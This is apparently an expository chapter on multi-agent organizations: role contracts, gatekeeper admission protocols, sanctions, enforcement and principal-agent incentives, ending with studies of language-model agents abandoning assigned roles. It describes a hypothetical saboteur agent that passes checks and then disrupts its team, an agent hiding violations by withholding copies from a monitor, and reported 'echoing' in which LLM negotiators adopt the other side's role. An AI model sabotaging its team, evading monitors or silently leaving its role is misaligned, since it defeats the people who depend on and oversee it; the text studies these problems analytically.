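
The **interaction model** contains the agreements the players make with one another. The same organizational model can have many social models as members come and go, and the same members can make many different agreements.

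Dignum and colleagues illustrate an interaction contract with the sale of a bicycle. The organizational model requires only that buyers pay for what they buy. The two traders agree that the seller will deliver the bicycle within two days and that the buyer will then pay €500 within one day. If the bicycle doesn't arrive, the sale is cancelled. If the payment is late, the buyer owes €510. Traders who didn't trust each other could agree to exchange the bicycle and the money through a third party without changing the organizational model. The contract has no clause for a buyer who never pays the €510, so the society's general norms apply, and they might require expelling the buyer.

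### Two contracts for one role

A social contract must specify the role, the rules and scenes that apply, the period, the price or other conditions, and the sanctions. Dignum and colleagues compare it to an employment contract.

In the Knowledge Market, a specialist wants to know about competitors' prices. Her agent applies for the role of knowledge seeker and gets a contract with three clauses, covering which knowledge bases it may use, what it must publish, and what its partners may do with the knowledge it provides.

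Another seeker can have different terms. Dignum and colleagues mention that members working on new products may want to keep their knowledge within a small group. Suppose that Carla is one of them:

| | Anne's agent | Carla's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Knowledge seeker | Knowledge seeker |
| Access | Knowledge bases 1, 3 and 7 | Knowledge base 3 |
| Knowledge it receives | Must publish it in knowledge base 3 if the owner allows this | The same |
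| Knowledge it provides | Partners may publish it in any knowledge base they can access | Partners may not publish it |

Anne's agent has no duty to publish a report it gets from Carla's agent, because Carla doesn't allow publication. Carla can therefore join on her own terms without anyone rewriting Anne's contract or the seeker's role.

Anne's contract lacks the period, price and sanctions that a social contract is supposed to contain. The Knowledge Market's norms can make up for the missing sanctions. For example, members that break their commitments get lower priority in later exchanges. The missing period is a bigger problem, because nothing in the contract would end her agent's access if she changed jobs.

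In the simplest negotiation, the organization offers the standard role and the agent accepts it or stays out. An agent like Bob, who wanted to review three papers instead of five, needs a more flexible process, in which both sides must be able to reason about goals and norms.

### The gatekeeper's questions

A gatekeeper agent negotiates on the organization's behalf. Its role is institutional, so the organization's designers program it themselves. An extension of OperA gives it a protocol for finding out whether applicants are qualified.

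Blocks World for Teams, a simulation for studying teamwork, provides a simple example. Robots have to collect coloured blocks from several rooms and put them in a "drop zone" in a given colour order. A robot can see a room's blocks only from inside, and each room and the drop zone can hold only one robot at a time. The robots can't see one another but can send messages. If a robot drops a block in a hall, the block disappears.

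Outside agents can apply for two roles. A searcher checks the rooms and tells the others where the blocks are and what colours they have. A deliverer picks up the right blocks and takes them to the drop zone. Each role definition can include four kinds of required capability, which for the searcher are:

| Kind of capability | Example for the searcher |
|---|---|
| To perform an action | Go to a place |
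| To perceive something | See blocks and their colours |
| To communicate something | Send other agents information about blocks |
| To achieve a goal | Have all the rooms checked |

Suppose that an agent called `r1` wants to be a searcher. It sends the gatekeeper the message

`!rea(r1, searcher)`

The exclamation mark indicates a request, and `rea` stands for role enactment. The gatekeeper looks up the role's required capabilities and asks about each of them in turn. With the name of the capability shortened, one of these questions is

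`?cap(r1, see-colours)`

If `r1` can see colours, it replies `:cap(r1, see-colours)`, where the colon indicates a statement. Otherwise it replies `:notCap(r1, see-colours)`. When `r1` has confirmed every required capability, the gatekeeper sends

`:rea(r1, searcher)`

and `r1` is now a searcher. If `r1` lacks a capability, the gatekeeper rejects the request.

The requirements continue to apply after admission. Formally, each is an obligation that lasts as long as the agent plays the role, such as

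*O_searcher(ableToPerceive(colour(Block, Colour)))*

In the Dignums' logic, a robot whose colour sensor broke would immediately stop being a searcher. Here it is still a searcher but violates its obligation to see colours, so the organization can decide whether to repair or replace it. This is more realistic, although the robot can't meet that obligation while its sensor is broken.

### Strict and relaxed admission

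A designer can make admission strict by forbidding the gatekeeper to admit any agent that lacks a required capability. The role may then stay vacant if the only applicant lacks a minor one.

The designer could relax the rule by requiring a minimum number of capabilities, but this treats them all as equally important. A searcher with every capability in the table except sending messages would have three of the four, but the deliverers would never learn what it had found. It would be better to mark certain capabilities as essential and be flexible about the rest.

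The gatekeeper can also keep the strict rule and suggest a different role. For instance, a colour-blind robot can't be a searcher but could become a deliverer, since the searchers can tell it which block to fetch. It would depend entirely on their reports and couldn't notice a mistake in them. A team could also fill a single role, with one agent seeing the colours and another sending the messages, but the protocol's designers leave this option for future research.

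### Checking the answers

So far, the gatekeeper is relying on `r1`'s own claim about what it can do. That claim could be a lie or an honest mistake. Jensen and colleagues mention a definition under which an agent can achieve a goal if it has at least one plan for it. An agent using this definition may get stuck in the first room after saying that it can check them all.

The gatekeeper could ask for a certificate from a trusted third party. This is easy for the organization, but someone has to examine the agent, and the certificate may become inaccurate if the agent's owner changes its program.

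In a trial run, the gatekeeper could send `r1` into a room with known blocks and compare its report with what is there. This tests the capability directly, but it doesn't show that the agent will work as hard once it has the role.

Reputation gives evidence from a longer period, because the gatekeeper can learn how the agent behaved elsewhere. It doesn't help with a newcomer, and it may mislead if the earlier jobs were very different from the new role.

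The gatekeeper could also ask the owner for the agent's code and test it with verification software. In principle, this can cover situations that would never come up in a trial. But it is by far the most complicated method, and it requires access to the agent's code, whereas OperA treats agents as black boxes.

Finally, the gatekeeper can monitor agents after admitting them and use the results when they apply again. The amount of monitoring can depend on how sensitive the work is. A failure may do harm before the gatekeeper notices it, so monitoring suits a block-collecting robot better than an agent that allocates donated organs.

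### What the gatekeeper doesn't ask

The protocol tests what an agent can do but not why it wants the role. Suppose `r2` belongs to someone who wants the team to fail. The robot applies to be a deliverer, truthfully reports that it can move, pick up blocks and put them down, and passes a trial run. Once admitted, it carries the blocks into the hall and drops them there, so they disappear. It could also enter the drop zone and stay there, which would prevent every other robot from delivering anything. Both kinds of sabotage require only the capabilities of an ordinary deliverer.

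OperA deliberately leaves out an agent's reasons for wanting a role, which Dignum and colleagues call "not relevant" from the point of view of society design. Their gatekeeper in the Knowledge Market has a step called "ask-intentions", but its only parameters are the applicant and a role, so the gatekeeper seems to ask which role the applicant wants, not why. The gatekeeper also checks whether applicants belong to the specialists' network. This keeps out most people with no legitimate business there, but not a member who wants to collect colleagues' ideas and give nothing back.

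Asking `r2` about its motives probably wouldn't help, since it could lie, and a trial run can show a skill but can't rule out a hidden aim. The organization has more control over the terms of the contract. For example, it could require deliverers to leave the drop zone within a minute. A robot that stayed longer would break its contract whatever its motive, though the organization would still have to enforce the rule.

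### How an agent chooses a role

Before applying, an agent has to decide whether it wants the role. Researchers call an agent organization-aware if it can understand a description of an organization and use it to make such decisions.

AORTA (Adding Organizational Reasoning to Agents) lets existing agent programs reason about an organization. It is a separate component with its own beliefs about the organization, and it runs before the agent's own reasoning and exchanges goals and beliefs with it. A programmer can therefore add AORTA to different kinds of agent without redesigning them, and each agent still uses its own plans. Many earlier designs instead changed the agent's main reasoning procedure, which could also affect behaviour unrelated to organizations.

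In each cycle, AORTA updates the obligations, lists what the agent could do in the organization, and acts on at most one of these options. The programmer controls the choice with rules of the form

`option : context → action`

Jensen and colleagues use the example of a call for tenders to build a bridge. An agent called Eve is able both to submit a bid and to evaluate other agents' bids, so AORTA lists bidder and evaluator as possible roles. Eve has the goal of evaluating bids, so it follows this rule:

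`role(evaluator) : goal(evaluated(Bid, Result)) → enact(evaluator)`

AORTA lists a role as an option if the agent can achieve even one of the role's main objectives, so a strict gatekeeper would reject some applications for the roles it lists. But AORTA has no gatekeeper. An agent takes up a role by recording that it plays the role, and it can then tell the other agents. In an organization with a gatekeeper, the agent would have to apply first and record the role only after being accepted.

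AORTA also can't represent much of a social contract. It uses a simplified description of an organization, with roles, objectives, dependencies between roles, and conditional obligations. Jensen and colleagues show how to translate much of OperA's organizational model into this form, but the translation leaves out groups and rights. The conditional obligations belong to roles, so every player of a role starts with the same ones. Anne's agent could learn from AORTA what seekers in general must do, but not which knowledge bases it may use or that Carla has different terms.

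### Leaving and delegating

AORTA's formal rules give an agent the option to leave a role once it believes it has achieved all the role's main objectives. The programmer's rules then determine whether it leaves.

These rules deal fairly well with a buyer that leaves an auction before paying. When an agent gives up a role, AORTA deletes the record that the agent plays it but keeps the obligations that are already active. If the buyer hasn't paid by the deadline, AORTA records a violation even though the buyer has left the role. Other agents that use AORTA and know about the purchase can keep their own records of the debt.

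Delegation uses the dependencies between roles. If an agent's role depends on another role for an objective the agent is considering, AORTA gives the agent the option of asking a player of that other role to achieve the objective. An agent that has achieved something others depend on gets the option of telling them. AORTA addresses these messages to a role, and the agent then chooses a particular player of that role.

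In the Dignums' logic, delegation relies on authority, but in AORTA it is only a request. The other agent may ignore the request or never receive it, and the sender may then believe that another agent is doing the job when none is.

Some agents can't reason about organizations even with help. In *Dimensions of Organizational Coordination*, Jensen, Aldewereld and Dignum suggest giving such agents middleware, a program that interprets the organization's description and assigns them tasks step by step. This lets simpler agents take part but gives them less say in how to divide the work.

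The paper also distinguishes restricted systems, whose designers assume that the agents want to achieve the organization's objectives, from regulated systems, in which agents may have other plans and risk sanctions. The simplest combination is a restricted system with middleware, and the most complex is a regulated system in which the agents do their own reasoning. The paper's programs are only for restricted systems, so they avoid the problem of an agent like `r2`.

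### What the implementations demonstrated

In *The AORTA Architecture*, Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen connected AORTA to Jason, a platform for programming agents. They adapted Blocks World for Teams to represent a fight after a football match. The blocks are injured fans, the drop zone is an ambulance, and the agents play medics, police officers and fans who try to block the rooms.

In Jensen and colleagues' example, AORTA gives a medic the goal of finding the injured, and the medic's own Jason program visits the rooms. Once the medic has visited them all, AORTA tells the other medics and makes rescuing the injured the next option. If a fan blocks a room, the medic asks a police officer to remove the fan, because the medic's role depends on the officer's role for that task. AORTA decides which of the organization's objectives to pursue, and the agent's own program decides how. However, Jensen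 and colleagues assume that the medics and officers cooperate, and they don't compare the team with one that works without AORTA.

Jensen tested a different system with model checking, which examines every state that a program can reach. In this system, two agents write a scientific paper together. The editor produces the title, abstract and section titles, the writer adds the sections and references, and the editor writes the conclusion. The system has 251 possible states. Eleven of the twelve properties that Jensen tested held, including that the agents eventually fulfil every obligation and that they finish the paper. The twelfth property, that the editor would at some point become a writer, failed, as it should have.

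Generating all the states took about ten minutes on a laptop. Testing a property then took from under ten milliseconds to about sixteen seconds. These times are manageable for two agents, but the number of states can grow very quickly in larger systems.

The results are strong evidence about coordination because they cover every order in which the two agents might act, but they are much weaker evidence about how the agents choose roles. That version of AORTA suggested roles based on the agents' goals, so Jensen gave one agent an artificial goal called "editor" and the other a goal called "writer". The tasks were also artificial. For example, to write the abstract, the editor only recorded that it had done so, and this always succeeded.

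The bridge example tests more of AORTA, including how agents respond to a violation, but Jensen and colleagues had implemented only an earlier version and worked through the example on paper. Two companies submit bids of 10 and 12 before the deadline, and a third submits a bid of 6 after it. AORTA records the violation, so Eve ignores the late bid and chooses the bid of 10, which means the contractor loses the cheapest offer if the bids are prices.

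The example also contains a mistake. Under the organization's rules, the evaluator must evaluate all submitted bids by time 10, including late ones. Eve never evaluates the late bid, so at time 10 AORTA should record a violation by Eve as well. The designer could correct this by limiting the duty to bids that arrive on time. Jensen's test of whether agents eventually fulfil all their obligations would have revealed the mistake if someone had run it on the bridge example.

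## What must an organization do if its members do not share its objectives?

An agent may not do what it agreed to do, even if a gatekeeper has checked that it is able to and a contract records the agreement. The remedy depends on why the agent doesn't share the organization's objective. If a reviewer doesn't know what the conference needs, the chair can explain it. If the reviewer knows but doesn't care, the conference has to provide a reason to comply. If the reviewer wants the opposite, any reward or penalty the conference can offer or impose may be too weak, so the chair has to give the paper to someone else.

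### A good structure is not enough

In LAO, a "good" organization has lines of authority that lead from the roles in charge to agents that can do the work. Dignum and Dignum assume that players always try, but even then this structure guarantees only an attempt, which may fail because another agent interferes. Without that assumption, players may not even try, so a chair with authority over sixty qualified reviewers can receive no reports.

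The Dignums prepare for some failures with what they call a supervising duty. If a project leader delegates a piece of software to a programmer, and the programmer fails, perhaps because of illness, the leader has to take the task back and either do it or give it to someone else. The duty belongs to the role of project leader, whoever holds it. In symbols, it is

*(I_Z H_VU φ ∧ ◊(H_VU φ ∧ X¬φ)) → I_Z φ*

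where *Z* is the group of supervising roles and *V* is a group of agents playing the roles *U*. The formula is meant to cover a case in which the supervisors have the initiative for getting *V* to attempt φ, and *V* attempts it and fails. The supervisors then have the initiative for φ itself.

As printed, however, the condition can never be true. *X¬φ* means that φ is false in every world that could come next, but an attempt at φ requires at least one possible next world in which φ is true. The formula should refer only to the world that actually comes next.

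Even with this correction, the duty would apply only after a failed attempt. A programmer who is too ill or uninterested to start makes no attempt, so the task never returns to the leader. For members with their own goals, a better trigger would be a missing result at the deadline, whether or not anyone tried to achieve it.

### Judging members by what they do

An organization can observe that a result is missing, but not that a member lacks interest. *Animated Specifications of Computational Societies* (Artikis, Pitt and Sergot, 2002) defines an open society as one in which nobody can predict the members' behaviour, their internal design isn't public, and they don't necessarily have common goals. The definition doesn't depend on whether agents can enter and leave, so a fixed group of trading programs owned by rival companies is open in this sense.

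An organization whose members do not share its objectives has to make rules about their outward behaviour. A conference can't check whether a reviewer cares about quality, but it can check whether a report discusses the paper's main proof. In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot make a similar distinction for a merchant. The market's rules may let the merchant quote any price, while the merchant is programmed not to sell below cost. The market has no access to that restriction and doesn't need to enforce it.

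Someone or something must still observe what the members do. Artikis and colleagues built a program called the Society Visualiser, which computes each member's current permissions, obligations and sanctions from the events so far. They tested it on a society in which a cartographer agent invites three explorer agents to bid to map oil deposits. The test runs included agents that neglected their obligations.

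The Society Visualiser relies on each agent to send it a copy of every message the agent sends to another agent. An agent could hide a violation by not sending the copy. Having the communication channel make the copies would be safer, although they still wouldn't show whether an explorer's map was accurate.

### When a capable agent doesn't do what it is asked

Dignum and Dignum (2005), in *Task and Social Coordination in Agent Organizations*, give three reasons why an agent might commit itself to another's request:

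- **Power:** The chair's position lets it demand a review, so the request creates an obligation.
- **Authorization:** The reviewer has already agreed to accept certain requests. For example, Bob's agreement to review three papers lets the chair assign him three but not a fourth.
- **Charity:** The reviewer has no obligation to accept but chooses to do so, and the obligation begins with that answer.

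The 2005 paper informally describes power as the ability to *force* another agent to achieve something, but its axioms only give that agent an obligation. A capable reviewer may therefore fail to deliver because the request goes beyond what the reviewer agreed to, the message never arrives, or the reviewer decides to do something else.

An organization can also let agents choose their own work. In the paper's market form of organization, reviewers ask the chair for the submissions they want. This brings the job closer to the reviewers' own goals, since someone who wants an early look at a submission will probably read it. But a reviewer with a grudge can also ask for a rival's submission. The paper's description of this process is safer than its axiom because it leaves the decision to the chair, whereas the axiom obliges the chair to grant the request.

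In the hierarchical form, the chair assigns the papers, and the Dignums assume that agents are cooperative and not self-interested. This assumption removes the problem by definition. It also fits poorly with the economist Oliver Williamson's argument, which they cite, that societies tend to choose hierarchies when, among other things, the risk of opportunistic behaviour is high. On his account, a hierarchy is a way to control self-interested members, so its designer should expect some members to be self-interested.

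### Power, coordination and control

An obligation is of little use if the agent doesn't know about it or if nobody notices when the agent neglects it. Grossi, Dignum and colleagues (2005), in *Foundations of Organizational Structures in Multiagent Systems*, therefore distinguish three relations between roles. Each one strengthens the effect of an action that one agent, *a*, takes towards another, *b*:

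| Relation | Action | Effect without the relation | Effect with the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | *a* delegates a goal to *b* | Nothing certain | *b* has an obligation to achieve the goal |
| Coordination | *a* informs *b* of a fact | *b* may not take it in | *b* knows the fact |
| Control | *a* monitors whether *b* has done something | *a* knows whether *b* has done it | The same, and if the intended result is missing, *a* has an obligation to achieve it |

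Control also obliges *a* to monitor *b* whenever *a* knows that *b* has an obligation.

Grossi and colleagues point out that the three relations work best in different patterns, although many models use a single diagram of who is above whom. If two people can assign papers to the same reviewer, their orders may conflict, so it is usually better for only one to have that power. A second can still be useful as a reserve in case the first leaves. For information, it is usually better to have several channels, and for monitoring, several controllers. If all information starts from one role and none flows back, that role gets no feedback.

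Under one definition, an organization is sound if it meets two conditions wherever one role has power over another. Information must be able to travel from the first role to the second, directly or through other roles. Either the first role, which delegates, or a different role must also have control over the second.

These conditions leave a gap. Suppose the chair has power over the reviewers and can send them messages, while the conference secretary controls them. This conference is sound. The chair assigns paper 17 to Anne and tells her, but the definition doesn't require a way to tell the secretary. The secretary has to monitor Anne only if the secretary knows about her obligation, so if Anne does nothing, there may be nobody who has to check. The definition should also require a path for information from the chair to the secretary. The problem doesn't arise if the chair is the controller,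 because the chair knows which papers it has assigned.

Grossi and colleagues state two principles for organizations: agents should know their obligations, and the organization should ensure that its objectives are met. They call the second principle "successful performance", but its formula is much weaker than that name suggests. It requires only that, for each objective, some agent has it as a goal or an obligation. A conference could therefore satisfy the formula if its reviewers all had obligations to write reviews but had not written any.

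According to the paper, no structure can guarantee success. The controller may also neglect its obligations, and so may a second controller who watches the first. Each extra level makes success more likely, but nobody controls the last controller. A conference can reduce this problem by relying on people who already want the result. For example, authors who receive no reviews will usually complain, even if monitoring isn't part of their role.

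### Being able, having the power and being allowed

Artikis and Sergot distinguish what an agent can physically do, what it has the institutional power to do, and what it is permitted to do, so that they can describe obligations and violations precisely. Institutional power here means the ability to change an institution's facts, as in Boella and van der Torre, and not the power relation between roles that Grossi and colleagues describe.

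Artikis and Sergot illustrate the distinction with a priest whose church doesn't permit him to marry two people of different religions unless they promise to raise their children in his faith. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid, but the church may punish him. If he is too ill to hold the ceremony, he still has the power to marry them but can't use it.

Their main example is a version of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. A merchant quotes a price, and a consumer accepts it. The merchant then sends the goods and the consumer sends a payment order to a trusted intermediary, which completes the exchange. The rules have four levels:

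| Level | Example of a rule for consumers |
|---|---|
| Capability | Can send a payment order only with enough funds to cover it |
| Power | Can create a contract by accepting a valid quote that hasn't expired |
| Permission | May accept a quote only if it can afford the price |
| Sanction | Faces suspension or the loss of its role if it doesn't pay by the deadline |

Separating power from permission protects the other party to a deal. Suppose a consumer with €10 accepts a quote for €23. The consumer breaks a rule, but the contract is binding. If the designer treated power and permission as the same thing, the acceptance would have no effect, and a merchant that had relied on it would have no claim.

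An agent can also have permission without power. Under one version of the rules, a merchant is allowed to send a consumer a few unsolicited quotes, but these are only advertisements, and the consumer can't turn them into contracts by accepting them.

Designers have to decide whether a requirement should be an obligation on an agent or a condition for the whole procedure to be valid. In the mapping example, the winning explorer has to report its results. Artikis and colleagues treat this as an obligation, so an explorer that fails to report loses the power to take part in another round of bidding. If they had made the report a condition of validity, one agent's failure would undo everything the others had done.

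In a sample run of NetBill, an agent called `ag3` accepts a quote of 23 for a book it can't afford. It tries to give up its consumer role before paying, but it can't, because an agent with an outstanding obligation lacks the power to leave the role. This rule deals with buyers who take the goods and leave the auction before paying. `ag3` then sends a payment order for 13 and pays nothing more by the deadline, so it loses the consumer role as a sanction.

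This sanction removes an agent's obligations along with its role, so `ag3` gets the release it couldn't obtain by resigning. NetBill limits the damage because the intermediary can hold back the goods if the payment doesn't clear. Without an intermediary, the merchant might have lost the book and had no claim to the price. Suspension is often a better sanction because it takes away a consumer's powers but leaves its remaining obligations in place. In this example, however, the deadline itself cancels the obligation to pay, so the designer would also have to change that rule.

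### Preventing violations or responding to them

An organization can make violations impossible, which Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot called regimentation. Alternatively, it can leave them possible and respond when they occur, which is called enforcement. For example, a conference that wants to stop reviewers from reading colleagues' submissions could program its website to hide those papers, or it could leave them visible, record who opens them, and remove reviewers who break the rule.

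Regimentation needs no sanctions and works even against an agent determined to break the rule. FishMarket, an electronic auction house, uses programs called interagents to impose its rules on buyers and sellers. In NetBill, the system could physically block a forbidden quote.

Artikis and Sergot nevertheless advise against relying on regimentation alone. It makes a system rigid, which may discourage agents from joining, and it isn't always practical. The device that blocks violations can also break down, and the organization then needs another response. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) similarly criticize existing systems because they mostly constrain what agents can do, which severely limits the agents' autonomy.

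It is also easier to block an action than to compel one. A website can refuse a late report, but it can't make a reviewer write a good one, because that takes effort and judgment that only the reviewer can supply. Organizations can still regiment some obligations if they control the necessary resources, as when a bank takes a payment from an account without waiting for the customer to send it.

*The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, uses game theory to analyse a larger design problem that includes the choice between regimentation and enforcement and the choice of punishment. In practice, the two methods depend on each other. If a merchant could refuse to pay a fine, the market would need another sanction for the refusal, and perhaps another for refusing that one. At some point, the market has to do something that the merchant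 can't prevent. NetBill deducts fines directly from the merchant's account, and a suspended merchant's quotes have no effect.

The fines work only on merchants that have money. In the example, a merchant may send each consumer ten unrequested quotes and pays a fine for each one after that. Artikis and Sergot therefore add a rule that suspends a merchant once it has sent 100 unrequested quotes to any one consumer. But a merchant with no money could still send every consumer 99 such quotes, 89 of them forbidden, without any penalty. It would be better to suspend a merchant as soon as it can't pay a fine.

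### How large does a sanction have to be?

The following constructed example, with made-up numbers, shows how a sanction's size and the chance of detection work together. Writing a proper report costs a reviewer 4 units of effort. If the reviewer submits a worthless one instead, the conference detects this with probability 0.25 and imposes a sanction that costs the reviewer *S* units. A self-interested reviewer compares the certain cost of complying with the average cost of violating. Assuming that the reviewer complies when the two are equal, the condition is

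*4 ≤ 0.25 × S*, so *S* must be at least 16.

Now suppose that the most the conference can do is exclude the reviewer from next year's committee, which the reviewer values at 10 units. The conference then has to raise the probability of detection, *p*:

*4 ≤ p × 10*, so *p* must be at least 0.4.

If a check always reveals whether a report is worthless, and the chair picks reports to check at random, a conference with 300 reports has to check 120 of them instead of 75.

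The conference could also add a reward. Suppose it still checks only a quarter of the reports but pays a bonus *B* for each proper report it checks. The reviewer complies if *0.25 × (B + S)* is at least 4, so with a sanction of 10 the bonus must be at least 6. If everyone complies, the bonuses cost 75 × 6 = 450 units. Making 45 extra checks instead is cheaper if each check costs less than 10 units.

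Mistakes make enforcement harder. If the conference wrongly punishes 5% of proper reports, an agent that complies still risks the sanction. Violating the rule then raises the risk by only 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2, so the sanction must be at least 20. If the sanction is limited to 10, the conference would have to detect 45% of violations.

An opposed reviewer is also harder to deal with than an indifferent one. If the reviewer with a grudge gains 8 units when a rival's paper gets no proper report, and saves 4 units of effort, violating is worth 12 units. A sanction of 10 units can't outweigh this even if the conference detects every violation, so the chair has to keep that reviewer away from the paper.

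The example identifies what a designer has to estimate, although real reviewers may not know the probability of detection and many do careful work without any threat. It also shows how much deterrence depends on the controller. If the secretary who is supposed to check the reports finds it tedious and nobody checks the secretary, the probability of detection may fall to zero, and then no sanction is large enough to deter careless reviewing.

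### What principal-agent theory adds

Economists study such situations in principal-agent theory. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, relies on an agent that has different interests and knows something the principal doesn't. The agent may hide what it does, as when a reviewer writes a hasty report. This is called moral hazard. The agent may also hide something about itself before it joins, such as a grudge, which leads to adverse selection.

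Complying must be at least as good for the reviewer as violating, which is a simple case of what the theory calls an incentive constraint. The theory also has a participation constraint, which requires the agent to prefer accepting the job to staying out. A reviewer who intends to write proper reports loses 4 units on each one, so the committee seat must be worth at least 4 units per report to the reviewer. If the conference wrongly punishes 5% of proper reports with a sanction of 20, the average loss rises to 5. A heavier sanction may therefore improve the behaviour of those who join while driving away honest reviewers.

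Principal-agent theory can therefore account for the motives that the Dignums' logic leaves out. It can help explain why a self-interested agent would accept a role, whether it would do the work, and how much the organization would have to offer to make the work worthwhile.

But the theory usually takes the parties and their relationship as given, whereas a model of roles specifies who owes what to whom. For instance, Dignum and Dignum allow a reviewer to ask a student to read a paper and write the report. If the student writes nothing, a calculation of incentives can show how to motivate the reviewer or the student. The model of roles shows that the reviewer owes the conference the report and that the student, who has no role there, owes it nothing. It also shows who may impose a sanction, and which obligations pass to a new reviewer if the old one leaves. An organization with self-interested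 members needs to know both what they owe and how to motivate them.

### Teams that do share a goal

Some theories of teamwork assume instead that members share a goal. In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions, team members are committed to a result together and mutually believe that they are, meaning that each believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. A member who privately discovers that the goal has been achieved or has become impossible can't just stop working, because the commitment includes making the others aware of this.

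SharedPlans, a theory by Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus that builds on earlier work by Grosz and Candace Sidner, describes how a group can work from a plan that is still incomplete. Members intend to do their own parts and also intend that the group succeed. This gives them a reason to help one another and to avoid other plans that would interfere.

If Anne, Bob and the chair share the goal of a good programme, the designer needs fewer rules. When Anne learns that an author has withdrawn a paper, she tells the other reviewers so they don't waste time on it. When Bob falls ill, a colleague who has time offers to take his papers. A conference with indifferent reviewers might need a separate norm for each of these situations. The designer may also need fewer sanctions. In the constructed example, a reviewer who values a proper report at 4 units or more will write it without any threat.

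These benefits depend on the members actually sharing the goal. An outside agent, such as the robot that joined a team to make its blocks disappear, can claim to share the goal without sharing it, and an organization that relied on the claim would have no protection. Teams with a common goal also need some monitoring because, as Grossi and colleagues note, even benevolent agents can fail.

Designers can still borrow ideas from these theories without adopting their main assumption. OperA's landmarks, for example, follow earlier work on conversation protocols that used joint intention theory, but OperA does not require agents to share an intention.

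### Organizations and electronic institutions

Electronic institutions, such as auctions, require even less agreement than organizations because their participants need to know only their own objectives. Dignum and Dignum conclude that a model of an institution need not include delegation, responsibility or lines of authority.

The Dignums also distinguish institutions from organizations by how much each controls. They assume that an institution controls all interactions and allows only actions that lead to a successful outcome, so participants can't interfere with one another. Members of an organization need more freedom because they have to take care of part of its objectives. They may have different information and capabilities, so their attempts may conflict, which is why LAO distinguishes an attempt from a success.

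Not everyone uses "institution" this way. Artikis and colleagues consider open societies similar to institutions except that open societies don't necessarily have a goal, which implies that institutions do. The two views are compatible if an institution can have a purpose that its participants don't know. For example, the founders of a stock exchange may want to help companies raise money, while the traders only want to make a profit.

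An institution need not have total control either. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum discuss both regimenting and enforcing norms in electronic institutions, and enforcement makes sense only if participants can break the norms. Similarly, NetBill's traders have no common objective but can violate its rules.

The more useful difference is therefore responsibility for the result. If a painting goes unsold at an auction, no one has broken a rule, but a conference still needs reports on a paper that no reviewer wants to review.

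## Do teams of language-model agents keep roles and agents apart?

Programmers wrote the goals and rules of earlier software agents by hand. Many developers now build agents from large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and respond in text. A language-model agent typically combines such a model with tools, such as a booking system, and a prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work. Developers usually put the role in the prompt.

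### A role written as a prompt

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) set up negotiations between language-model agents, for example one acting for a customer and one for a hotel. Each agent's prompt includes its identity, its instructions and a private measure of success. The customer's shortest identity is "You are a customer agent booking a hotel room." A longer version adds that the agent should look for the best value within its constraints. The longest also adds that the agent isn't responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy.

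A role prompt gives a job, duties and limits, like the definition of a reviewer's role at a conference, but it is written in ordinary prose, so anyone who can read can inspect it. A developer can easily reassign the role by giving the same text to a different model. Shekkizhar and colleagues did this with 22 combinations of customer model and settings. The text can also remain in a file while no model is using it. In these respects, a role prompt is about as separate from the agent playing it as a role in OperA is.

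Enforcing the role is harder, since a prompt makes some replies more likely but rules nothing out. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town whose inhabitants have roles such as engineer or conflict mediator. The role appears in the prompt and doesn't restrict what the agent can do. The program that runs the town does enforce rules about places. For example, it blocks any attempt to vote outside the town hall. This is regimentation in Jones and Sergot's sense, but it depends on where an agent is, not on its role, so a mediator has no power that an engineer lacks.

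Developers can tie such restrictions to roles. For example, a conference could give only the chair's agent the tool for sending acceptance letters. Like role-based access control, this limits what an agent can do but doesn't make it do its job.

### Where the model's own dispositions sit

Unlike the agents that Dastani, van Riemsdijk and colleagues designed, a language model has no separate list of its own goals. Its tendencies are spread across billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The model uses the same weights to process the role prompt. A developer can delete the prompt when the job ends but can't simply look up which tendencies the model had before it was given the role.

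These tendencies may not be goals. Developers train most commercial models to be helpful assistants, and a model might offer help in every conversation without choosing its actions to bring about a particular outcome. "Disposition" is therefore a safer word than "agent goal", though a disposition can conflict with a role in much the same way.

*SPASM* (2026) hypothesizes that this happens because an assistant model asked to play a client tends to "snap back" to acting like an assistant, especially in long conversations. It then gives advice when it should be asking for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly found that customers' agents slipped into the seller's role more often than sellers' agents slipped into the customer's, possibly because the training data contain more examples of the business side. But they didn't examine the models' internal workings, and they tested far more models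 as customers than as sellers.

An organization also has less influence over a model than over an employee. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares firms with systems of language-model agents. Incentives in a firm depend on things like contracts and the balance of risk and reward, while those in a language-model system depend on a reward function that developers specify. A conference can influence a human reviewer by offering or withdrawing a committee seat, but this may have no effect on a language-model reviewer. In that case, a heavier sanction wouldn't make its reviews more careful, and the conference would have to change the model, the prompt or the checks.

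### How often agents leave their roles

Shekkizhar and colleagues call it "echoing" when an agent abandons its assigned identity and takes on its partner's. In one conversation, the customer's agent started talking like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

In more than 2,500 conversations, mostly about hotel rooms, cars and business supplies, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% across models. GPT-5 echoed in 2–10% of conversations, depending on the subject, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 64–73%, even when its prompt spelled out the limits of its role. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less often than the others (32.8% compared with 37.7%), and more reasoning effort didn't help. On average, echoing began between the seventh and eighth turns.

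Such failures are easy to miss because the agents still finish the task. About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only in these. Requiring each reply to state the agent's role reduced the rate of echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models they tested. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may be different for current ones.

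*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence of similar drift in other experiments, where models depart from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation and eventually return to their default way of responding. One proposed cause is that the role prompt loses influence as the conversation gets longer. *SPASM* suggests that drift can also reinforce itself when two agents talk to each other. If one departs from its role, the other responds to those messages and may drift in the same direction.

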